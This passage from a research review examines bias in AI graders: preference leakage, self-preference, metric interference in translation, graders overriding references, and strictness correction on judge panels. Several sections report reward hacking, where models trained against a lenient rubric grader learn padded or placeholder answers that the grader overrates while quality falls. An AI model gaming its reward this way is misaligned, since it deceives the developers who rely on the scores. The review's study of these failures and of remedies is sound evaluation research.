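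In the family rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the data, but other models from their families graded the outputs. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the first pair of graders, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the second. The older pair's low score may reflect distance within the family, as Li and colleagues suggest. But these models were also weaker graders, and more random verdicts bring the score closer to zero. Under either explanation, having the grader's own text in the training history affected the score more than having a grader from the same family.

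Real training sets usually mix sources. Li and colleagues replaced varying amounts of the generator's text with human writing or with text from many other models. Leakage rose steadily as the generator's share increased from 10% to 70%, and they found no threshold below which it vanished.

Leakage depended heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers, gave the 23.6% above. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the generator only chose the better of two answers written by the student, gave 5.2%. Showing the student four of the generator's answers in the prompt, without training, gave −2.7%. So most of the leakage came from imitating the generator's text, but a little may also have come through its choices.

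Smaller students tended to show more leakage. Among Llama 3 students, the leakage score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model learns little from its teacher beyond repeated surface features such as format. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on programming and writing.

### Whether graders recognise their students

The graders could not recognize answers from their own students, the models trained on their data. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when asked whether a single answer came from their student. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Llama's result is too far below 50% to be pure guessing, so it may have mistaken the other student's answers for those of its own. The answers did contain clues to their source, since BERT, a small and much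 older language model, learned to tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

This favours familiarity over recognition as an explanation, at least for student models. A grader can prefer text that resembles its own without being able to identify which model wrote it, so asking graders whether they recognise a model's text does not test for leakage.

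To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers to remove the original style, format or wording, one at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Rewriting by a single model makes two students' answers more alike whatever it removes, which would lower the score by itself, so it is uncertain whether removing particular features caused the drops.

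The final version of the study also tests remedies, using pairs of answers that humans have judged and that involve models trained on GPT-4's outputs. It measures error bias, which is the rate at which the grader wrongly favours the target model minus the rate at which it wrongly favours the other model. An error bias of zero means the two rates are equal.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
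| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall correction, estimated on separate examples | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated on similar examples | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy helped much. Paraphrasing did nothing here, although rewriting had halved the leakage score for one pair of graders. The test data may explain the difference. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, while the appendix describes pairs that compare GPT-4's answer with its student's. In the pairs described in the appendix, error bias would mostly measure self-preference.

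### Choosing translations with the metric that scores them

The problem is stronger when developers use a grader's scores to build a system and then use the same grader to report its quality. Machine translation researchers have studied this closely because their automatic metrics have long served both purposes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. A metric M normally computes a score M(x, h(x), r) from the source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference translation r. Under interference, the translation depends on the metric, so the score becomes M(x, h(x; M), r).

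Interference is indirect when the metric shapes the system's training. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of the small model Gemma-2B on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, choosing the pairs at random or by the scores of one of three metrics. For translation from English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, but the margins over the other metrics' selections were small. The metrics mostly scored models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random pairs. CometKiwi, for example, gave 73.0 to its own model, 72.1 to MetricX's and 67.8 to the random one.

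Direct interference, where the metric is used to pick among finished translations, distorts scores more. The researchers generated 20 candidates for each sentence with a translation model and used a metric to select one. The next table shows the Chinese-to-English results when the selecting metric was one of two language-model graders, Prometheus 2 or InstructScore. COMET is a neural metric, and chrF counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. Higher is better in every column.

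| Who chose the translation | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (the model's default output) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each grader's scores showed a large gain from its own choices and a slight gain from the other grader's, while both translation metrics, COMET and chrF, showed a loss. A developer who selected with one grader and reported the other's scores would have announced a small improvement even though both metrics had fallen.

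Related metrics can therefore mislead even when they aren't used to select outputs. In the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, a system that chose its outputs with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not with human judges. Pombal and colleagues checked how well different metrics reproduced the human rankings involving this system. COMET scored 0.828 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and every other single metric they tried scored lower, between 0.596 and 0.822.

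Their own remedy, MintAdjust, learns from unaffected systems to predict the COMET score from other scores, then replaces the suspect COMET score with that prediction. In the main test it also reached 0.828, but among the strongest systems it raised accuracy only from 0.678 to 0.685. A version that used only metrics with access to a reference translation, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866.

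The field has since become more careful. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic rankings may favour systems that use metrics to select their outputs, and says that the human evaluation will replace those rankings. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserves one metric for selecting outputs, then reports five others and a human evaluation for English to Japanese. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same series as the selection metric, so the human evaluation is the better safeguard.

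### Reinforcement learning against a grader

Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, a model can learn what its grader overrates. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a held-out grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points.

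The first 29 points could mean that GPT-4o-mini is more lenient. The divergence is better evidence, because a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The answers also point to a real decline, although Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed. In a parallel run on science prompts, where Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, the late answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

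Because Claude cost 20 times as much per token, the researchers used it only for periodic checks. Their cheaper remedy randomly leaves 30% to 50% of the criteria out of each reward, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science, but gaps of 38 and 30 points, respectively, remained.

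A better training grader helps more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader, and checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three outside graders rejected.

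| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the GPT-4o-mini runs, most of the newly rewarded "improvements" were ones that no outside grader accepted. These figures are probably underestimates, because an error isn't counted if even one outside grader accepts the criterion as met. Both training graders and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI, so any leniency they share would also hide errors.

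A held-out grader can still give misleading results if it uses the same rubric as the training grader. The three outside graders compared the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and very little penalised errors or padding.

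All of this can happen even when the model is unrelated to its grader. These experiments measure every kind of grader mistake, and self-preference is only one kind that training could exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the training grader and observe when the reward departs from true quality, which makes it possible to study one bias at a time.

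The held-out grader also has to be independent of the training grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b both to supply the scores from which smaller Qwen3 graders learned and as the held-out grader. Models trained against graders that gave a score without reasoning earned nearly the maximum reward while their held-out scores fell. When the graders had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the models learned to write answers that received undeservedly high scores from gpt-oss-120b and, in one case, from GPT-4.1. A rising held-out score is therefore weak evidence of real improvement when the held-out grader taught the training grader. GPT-4.1 was not a fully independent check either, since it shares a developer with gpt-oss-120b.

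Scores alone can transmit a preference unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a grader a favourite animal, then had it score lists of numbers or invented words written by a small student model. The student earned more reward for lists to which the grader assigned a higher probability. The student's preference shifted towards the grader's animal in 17 of 48 conditions, although it never saw the animal's name during training. The shifts were typically too small to change the student's answers. A written verdict may also carry less information than a probability. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the grader and student came from different model families.

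### Keeping a grader in reserve

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one grader to supply the training signal for a system that ranks children's stories and a grader from another family to produce the reported results. Under its strict rule, developers must not use the second grader for training, tuning, prompt design or choosing a final version. That last condition is easy to break. If the developers of the medical model above had kept the version from step 240 because Claude's score peaked there, Claude would have become a selection grader, and they would have needed a third model to produce the reported results.

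Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training without using a grader reserved for evaluation. They measure how much the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers drops when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the outside graders' scores peaked. However, the measure doesn't account for anything the rubric omits.

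### When developers do not disclose their training data

An outside evaluator can start with what the developer has published about the model's training. Olmo 3's developers, for example, disclosed that GPT-4.1 graded answers for its training data, so HealthBench's original grader, also GPT-4.1, would be a poor sole judge of that model. Most developers publish less, so the evaluator has to infer from the model itself which other models helped train it.

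Early methods for identifying a student model's teacher were weak. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither similarity between outputs nor perplexity was reliable. Using recurring sequences of parts of speech worked much better than the 20% expected from guessing, but still produced many errors. Other methods need more access. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights to test candidate teachers, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the student's base model.

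*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that requires only current outputs. It compares a model's recurring sentence patterns with those of candidate teachers, and can leave the teacher unidentified if the match is poor. SCOUT consistently identified the source in publicly released models, even after later preference training and reinforcement learning. It is the most practical of the four methods for an evaluator choosing a grader, because it works on models available only through a paid service.

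A clean result from such a test would not rule out leakage. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* describes the true teacher as often ambiguous because models have learned so widely from one another. A source that supplied a tenth of the training text might also leave too faint a trace to detect. These methods look for a teacher's text, so they may not reveal a grader that supplied only rewards.

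The evaluator can also test for the effect directly by having graders from several developers score the same fixed set of responses. If one grader clearly favours a model, the evaluator has reason to exclude that grader from the model's score, whatever the cause. Models from different families can still be similar, and this check will miss any bias the graders share. The remaining safeguard is to have people judge a sample of the answers, including some on which the graders agree.

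## Experiments on the grader's own answer replacing the reference

A grader with no training link to a candidate can still misgrade it through own-answer leakage, as in the "Lando Norris" example. In a similar case, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its verdict on a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The reference and the candidate both gave "Bing Russell", but GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, so the candidate was wrong.

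GPT-4o was right about the book, since the experimenters had deliberately supplied a false reference. But its task was to check the candidate answer against that reference.

### Two references and two answers

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen graders (three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models). They used up to 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). For each question, they kept the original reference and made a swapped one. A random swap was an answer of the same type from another question, such as a different person's name. A plausible swap was a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote and that none of the graders accepted as true.

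GPT-4o then wrote a candidate answer to match each reference, and every grader saw all four combinations.

| | Candidate gives the original answer | Candidate gives the swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | should pass | should fail |
| Swapped reference | should fail | should pass |

The grader only has to check whether the two answers match. Its accuracy with a given reference is the average over that row, so a grader that failed every answer would score 50%. The next table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, where the drops were largest. (The last two columns come from a separate breakdown, which differs slightly from the published averages for some graders.)

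| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Passed answers that matched the swapped reference | Passed answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
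| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

The graders failed in different ways when the reference was swapped. GPT-4o passed about 14% of answers whether or not they matched the swapped reference. It behaved as though an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which no answer could do. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to replacing the reference with its own answer, since it passed the original answers more often than those that matched the swapped reference. The small reasoning version of Qwen-3 passed most answers that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge.

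These errors would distort a benchmark in different ways. If a fact has changed and the reference is up to date, a grader like GPT-4o would fail both up-to-date and outdated candidates, which lowers all their scores. A grader like the small reasoning model would pass both and hide the difference between them.

### How often ordinary grading would trigger the conflict

Random swaps can be absurd, such as one that puts the number of University of California campuses at 126 instead of 10. Plausible swaps are closer to a real conflict over a changed fact, and they reduced accuracy less. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and from 98.0% to 89.6% on FreshQA. Within FreshQA, the drop was smallest for fast-changing facts, where a grader's knowledge is most likely to be outdated.

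Lee and colleagues also ran a control to check whether swapping the reference caused trouble in itself. They took questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference (327 of the NQ-Open questions for GPT-4o) and used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. The gap between grading with the original and swapped references nearly disappeared. This showed that the graders could follow the instructions and output format, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came from conflict with the graders' knowledge.

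But the control doesn't entirely fit that explanation. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the grader's answer, so a grader that always relied on its own answer should have done worse with the original reference than with the swapped one. The graders did about equally well with both. Perhaps many of their wrong answers were little more than guesses, and graders override a reference only when they firmly know the answer. The other results fit this reading, since the drop was larger for stable facts and for swaps that brought in a famous person.

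Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. For GPT-4o with random swaps on SciQ, an instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the drop in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1, but step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 66.2. A drop that large leaves accuracy below 34%, lower than GPT-4o would get by failing every answer, so it must have passed answers that contradicted the reference more often than answers that matched it. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the drop slightly, from 22.0 points to 17.8.

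### Whether stronger graders follow the reference

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models grow, which is accurate for the Qwen models without reasoning. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the drop was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen-3, however, the larger model did much better, with a drop on SciQ of 13.8 points compared with 40.0 for the smaller one. GPT-5 nearly overcame the problem, never losing more than 2.8 points on any question set with either kind of swap.

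In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from tests of GPT-5.2, a later model. When the task was to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with what it knew to 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted it. The researchers suggest that stronger models may therefore be more biased as graders.

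This drop suggests the opposite problem, though, because GPT-5.2 followed the text in the prompt when it should have relied on its own knowledge. A grader with that habit would follow its reference too readily. More worryingly, when the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with an agreeing one, the widest such gap among the six models.

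Both results come from multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.2 answered, and neither involved grading. The study's only grading test used GPT-4o on 50 examples. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one case the reference was simply "Yes", meaning that one can treat a toothache at home. GPT-4o failed an answer that agreed but also recommended, as the supplied passage did, sanding off the decay and applying motor oil. (Outside a test, that would be a good reason to fail it.)

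The GPT-5 result deserves more weight because it comes from grading itself. It doesn't show that later models are equally reliable, but a developer can repeat the test on any grader by swapping a few hundred references.

### References that the grader wrote

Developers often lack a reference answer and have a model write one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the grader writes the reference itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, experts marked the answers, and five of the models then served as graders.

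The table shows how well three graders agreed with the experts when choosing the correct answer from a pair. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
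| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Using a grader's own answer as the reference helped when that answer was correct, but the grader needed less help in those cases. When the answer was wrong, agreement fell or stayed the same for all five graders in one format, but rose for two of them in direct scoring. The evidence that a self-written reference makes grading worse is therefore mixed, but there is much stronger evidence that it doesn't fix the problem, because a human-written reference raised agreement for every grader in both formats. The human-written reference also reduced the extra leniency that graders showed towards their own wrong answers.

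The experiment somewhat favours human references. The experts who marked the answers could see the human-written solution, so a grader using the same solution would share any mistake in it. This bias probably can't explain a rise from 0.16 to 0.83, but it matters for smaller differences.

On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers as references and 0.46 with no reference. The intervals for the first two overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that it is enough for a person to verify a model's answer rather than write the reference.

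Verifying model-written references is essential because they are often faulty. Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. When they edited human references to make them wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, less than half the figure without a reference. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause a similar drop, and agreement was 0.50.

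The edited solutions kept the style of real ones and were more believable than a random swap, which may explain why graders followed them but ignored the false references in the swapped-reference study. Graders may therefore override an absurd reference but still follow a believable wrong one. This is a problem for developers because genuine mistakes in an answer key are usually believable.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows what current graders lose without an answer key. Lin had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer and grade questions from Taiwanese national exams. On twelve of the questions, the models graded with the full rubric, with only the official answer, or with neither. The exam board had not published an official answer for a few questions.

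Lin measured the share of variation in scores that came from real differences between answers rather than between graders. This share was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks without the official answer. They still separated good answers from bad on questions the graders could work out themselves, such as a maths problem. On questions that required the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third.

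Lin also found that, with the rubric in place, neither family gained from grading its own work. Sonnet's answers scored 0.012 higher than Luna's when Luna graded and 0.003 higher when Sonnet graded. This is encouraging, but the main test had only 24 questions, and no human examiner marked the answers.

### Solving the problem before or after reading the candidate

Without a reference, a grader can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the candidate's. If it reads the candidate's answer first, that answer can leak into the grader's own solution.

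*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured this with the small model Qwen3-4B. The model passed 71.9% of wrong answers when asked to verify them. It passed only 1.2% when told to write its own answer before comparing, with the same wrong answers still in view. The model could already solve the problems, since the answer it wrote first was correct 97% of the time. The paper studies models trained to win a grader's approval, so the 71.9% figure may be too high for ordinary mistakes.

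Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a milder form of the same leniency in eleven graders that reasoned step by step while seeing the candidate's answer. All of them passed more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. So asking a grader to reason isn't enough to prevent leniency if the candidate's answer can influence that reasoning.

Lin and colleagues' results also show that the effect of a grader's knowledge is easy to overstate. On the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 90.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 35.3 on those it had answered incorrectly. F1 combines the share of passed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that pass. It therefore depends partly on how many candidate answers are correct, and hard questions produce fewer correct ones. A grader that passed every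 answer would have an F1 of 89 if 80% of the answers were correct and 33 if 20% were. When Lin and colleagues analysed correct and incorrect candidates separately, they found that much of the apparent effect came from this difference in the share of correct candidates.

Giving each grader its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation between answering and grading correctly by an average of 0.35. This makes it easier to choose a grader, because a model's test scores then predict how well it grades. It also makes the grades depend more on the grader's own mistakes.

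A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the grader solves a problem without seeing the candidate's answer and passes the candidate only if the two final answers match. Let p be the chance that the grader is right, and let s be the chance that it makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate when it is wrong itself. If the grader's errors are unrelated to whether the candidate is right,

correct answers failed = 1 − p
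wrong answers passed = (1 − p) × s.

At p = 0.97, the grader marks only 3% of correct answers as wrong. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions correctly, so at p = 0.681 it would mark almost a third of correct answers as wrong. The real figure would probably be lower, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

The value of s is probably higher for the grader's relatives, so this method can favour them even if the grader has no preference for their style. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ordinary verification, where a grader accepts more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble the grader's own.

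Common grading software doesn't separate solving the question from grading the answer. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examined the default templates and documented examples in eight toolkits, including DeepEval, LangChain and OpenAI Evals. All of them present the question, the candidate's answer and any reference in a single call. Nine of the templates and examples include an instruction to work through the problem step by step, with the candidate's answer already in view.

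The prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reprints, instructs the grader to write its own answer before judging, but both candidates' answers are already in the prompt. It then instructs the grader to compare those answers with its own, even for creative requests with no single right answer. If the grader is also a candidate, this could give it an advantage by making its own style the standard.

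### Choosing a reference and when to show it

When a question has a definite answer, the evidence favours a reference that a person has written or checked. The checker should know the subject, since even experts needed about an hour to create, clean and verify each of the finance questions. But a developer does this work only once per question, and a good reference saves money on grading. In Lin's exam study, the two cheapest graders agreed with each other at least as well as the two most expensive.

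A model can draft the reference, preferably a model unrelated to the grader and the candidates. If the grader drafts it, checking the draft removes factual errors but may leave the grader's style and choice of emphasis. Krumdick and colleagues warn that self-preference could remain in that case, though they did not test it with verified references.

The reference should also cover other acceptable answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders tend to pass wrong answers when they have no reference, but when they have one, they fail correct answers that it omits. These correct answers may be less specific than the reference, or give a different item from a long list of valid ones. Averaging several graders doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

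Some questions are hard to grade even with a reference and several graders. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had three models grade free-form answers against references. All three agreed on 72% to 75% of answers to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on 86% to 96% of answers to two sets of more ordinary factual questions. Human annotators also agreed less often on TruthfulQA, so the questions themselves account for part of the difference.

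The grader should see a verified reference when it grades, but it can first solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the reference or the candidate's answer. If its answer conflicts with the reference, a person can check which is wrong before any candidate loses marks. This adds only one call per question, because the same solution can be used for every candidate.

Without a reference, the grader's separate solution becomes the standard, and a program can compare the final answers if the format is simple enough. This makes sense only for subjects where the grader scores well on similar questions with known answers. For a finance exam that the grader would fail a third of the time, the developer needs a verified key or a human marker. An essay prompt or a request for advice may have no single answer to write down in advance.

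## Trials of separate graders and panels

When no reference answer can settle the grade, the main protection is the choice of grader. Developers can keep a model from grading its own outputs, those of related models, or any outputs in the comparison. They can also use several graders instead of one. The table lists the usual forms of separation, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
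|---|---|---|
| Leave the grader out of the ranking | Self-preference | Preference for relatives, for models trained on the grader's text and for other models that resemble it |
| Bar each grader from grading its own family | Self-preference and family preference | Preference for students and similar models from other families, plus a new distortion from strict and lenient graders |
| Take the grader from a family with no candidate | Self-preference and family preference, with the same grader for everyone | Preference for students and similar models |
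| Use different graders for training, selection and the final report | Gains from fitting a system to one grader's mistakes | Mistakes that the graders share |

Excluding the grader from the ranking is the easiest rule and the least effective. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have graded its sibling Terra under this rule, and graders in that study seem to have favoured their siblings as well as themselves.

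Using a grader from a model family that isn't being tested avoids this problem, and it works well when comparing models from two or three companies. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a guide to testing models for a particular application, recommends this for any comparison between vendors, but the grader in its own chatbot test comes from the same family as one of the compared models. Finding such a grader may be impossible in a large ranking. A recent benchmark of crisis support covered 25 models from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which left few strong models from other developers to use as graders.

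The last design separates stages of work rather than companies, so developers can combine it with any of the others. None of the rules about model families prevents preference leakage.

### How barring own-family grades distorts a ranking

When a panel has graders from several competing families and bars each one from scoring its own family, different sets of graders score different candidates. If some graders are stricter than others, a candidate's score depends partly on which grader the rule removes.

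Suppose companies A, B and C each enter one candidate and supply one grader. The candidates deserve 72, 71 and 70 points. No grader favours any candidate, but grader A adds 6 points to every score and grader C subtracts 6. Grader B is accurate.

| Candidate | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Average of all three | Average without its own company's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 72 | 66 | 72 | 69 |
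| B | 77 | 71 | 65 | 71 | 71 |
| C | 76 | 70 | 64 | 70 | 73 |

The rule reverses the full panel's correct ranking. Candidate A loses its lenient grader and drops to last, while candidate C loses its strict grader and rises to first.

The remaining six grades are enough to correct this. Graders A and B both scored candidate C, at 76 and 70, so A is 6 points more lenient than B. Graders B and C both scored candidate A, at 72 and 66, so C is 6 points stricter than B. Adjusting the grades for these differences restores the scores of 72, 71 and 70 for candidates A, B and C.

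The repair fails if a grader inflates its grades for a candidate outside its family. If candidate C had trained on text from company A's model, grader A might give it 80 instead of 76. Comparing graders A and B on candidate C would then make A look 10 points more lenient, but comparing them indirectly, through grader C, would make A look only 6 points more lenient. The two estimates would conflict, and the six grades would not be enough to tell which was wrong. It is safer to estimate strictness from a larger set of candidates whose families have no grader on the panel.

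AI graders differ substantially in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a test in which 12 AI graders scored every essay in a set from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. The strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On a second collection of essays, the AI graders' spread was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

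### A ranking that needed the correction

For the crisis-support benchmark *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 718 conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm, along with 6,901 yes-or-no criteria for a good reply. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every reply, and a majority vote decided each criterion. Eleven of the 25 candidate models shared a developer with one of the graders. The top-ranked model, Muse Spark 1.2, came from Meta, as did Maverick, the most lenient grader, so its first place needed checking.

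The researchers rescored those 11 candidates without the grader from each candidate's own family. With two graders left, a criterion counted as met only if both marked it as met, so every score fell. To measure how much of the drop was unrelated to family, the researchers also rescored the 14 unrelated candidates, removing one grader at a time. Those candidates' scores fell by an average of 0.076 without Maverick, 0.061 without Opus, and 0.023 without Gemini.

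The table shows what this does to six of the related candidates. (The last column adds the unrelated candidates' loss back to the reduced score.)

| Candidate | All three graders | Without its own family's grader | Loss for unrelated candidates | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 0.884 | 0.815 | 0.076 | 0.891 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.716 | 0.653 | 0.061 | 0.714 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.714 | 0.651 | 0.061 | 0.712 |
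| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.689 | 0.670 | 0.023 | 0.693 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.412 | 0.365 | 0.076 | 0.441 |

Excluding graders' scores for models in their own family, without correcting for how strict each grader is, moves both Gemini models above both Claude models. This happens only because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest grader, so excluding its scores hurt the Gemini models least. Correcting for strictness restores the original order.

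A single average correction would not have been enough. Rein and colleagues calculate that subtracting 0.053 from every model would have made Muse Spark 1.2 look slightly favoured by the grader from its own family and the Google models look harshly graded by theirs. With the separate corrections, Muse Spark 1.2 lost 0.007 less than an unrelated candidate would have, and no family showed a material advantage from having a grader on the panel.

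The separate corrections still assume that removing a given grader lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. A candidate near the top of the scale probably has fewer disputed criteria to lose, so Muse Spark 1.2 may have had a small advantage that this method doesn't reveal. A second panel with no Meta model, made up of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Luna, provides better evidence for Muse Spark's first place. This panel scored the candidates 0.045 lower on average but put the same five models on top in the same order, and no candidate moved by more than two places.

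The lack of family preference here seems to conflict with the strong preference found in the medical rankings. The choice of graders may explain much of the difference. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick did not favour itself either, and Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated its own failures about as strictly as other models'. The crisis-support panel had no grader from OpenAI, whose models showed the strongest self-preference in the medical rankings and on code. The format also differed, and ranking eight answers side by side leaves more room for subjective judgement than checking a single criterion.

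### Estimating strictness

For direct scores, where strictness matters most, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which researchers in educational testing developed for human examiners. It gives the probability that a candidate receives score k as

P(k) ∝ exp(Σ (θ − δ − α − τ_m)), summed over m from 1 to k.

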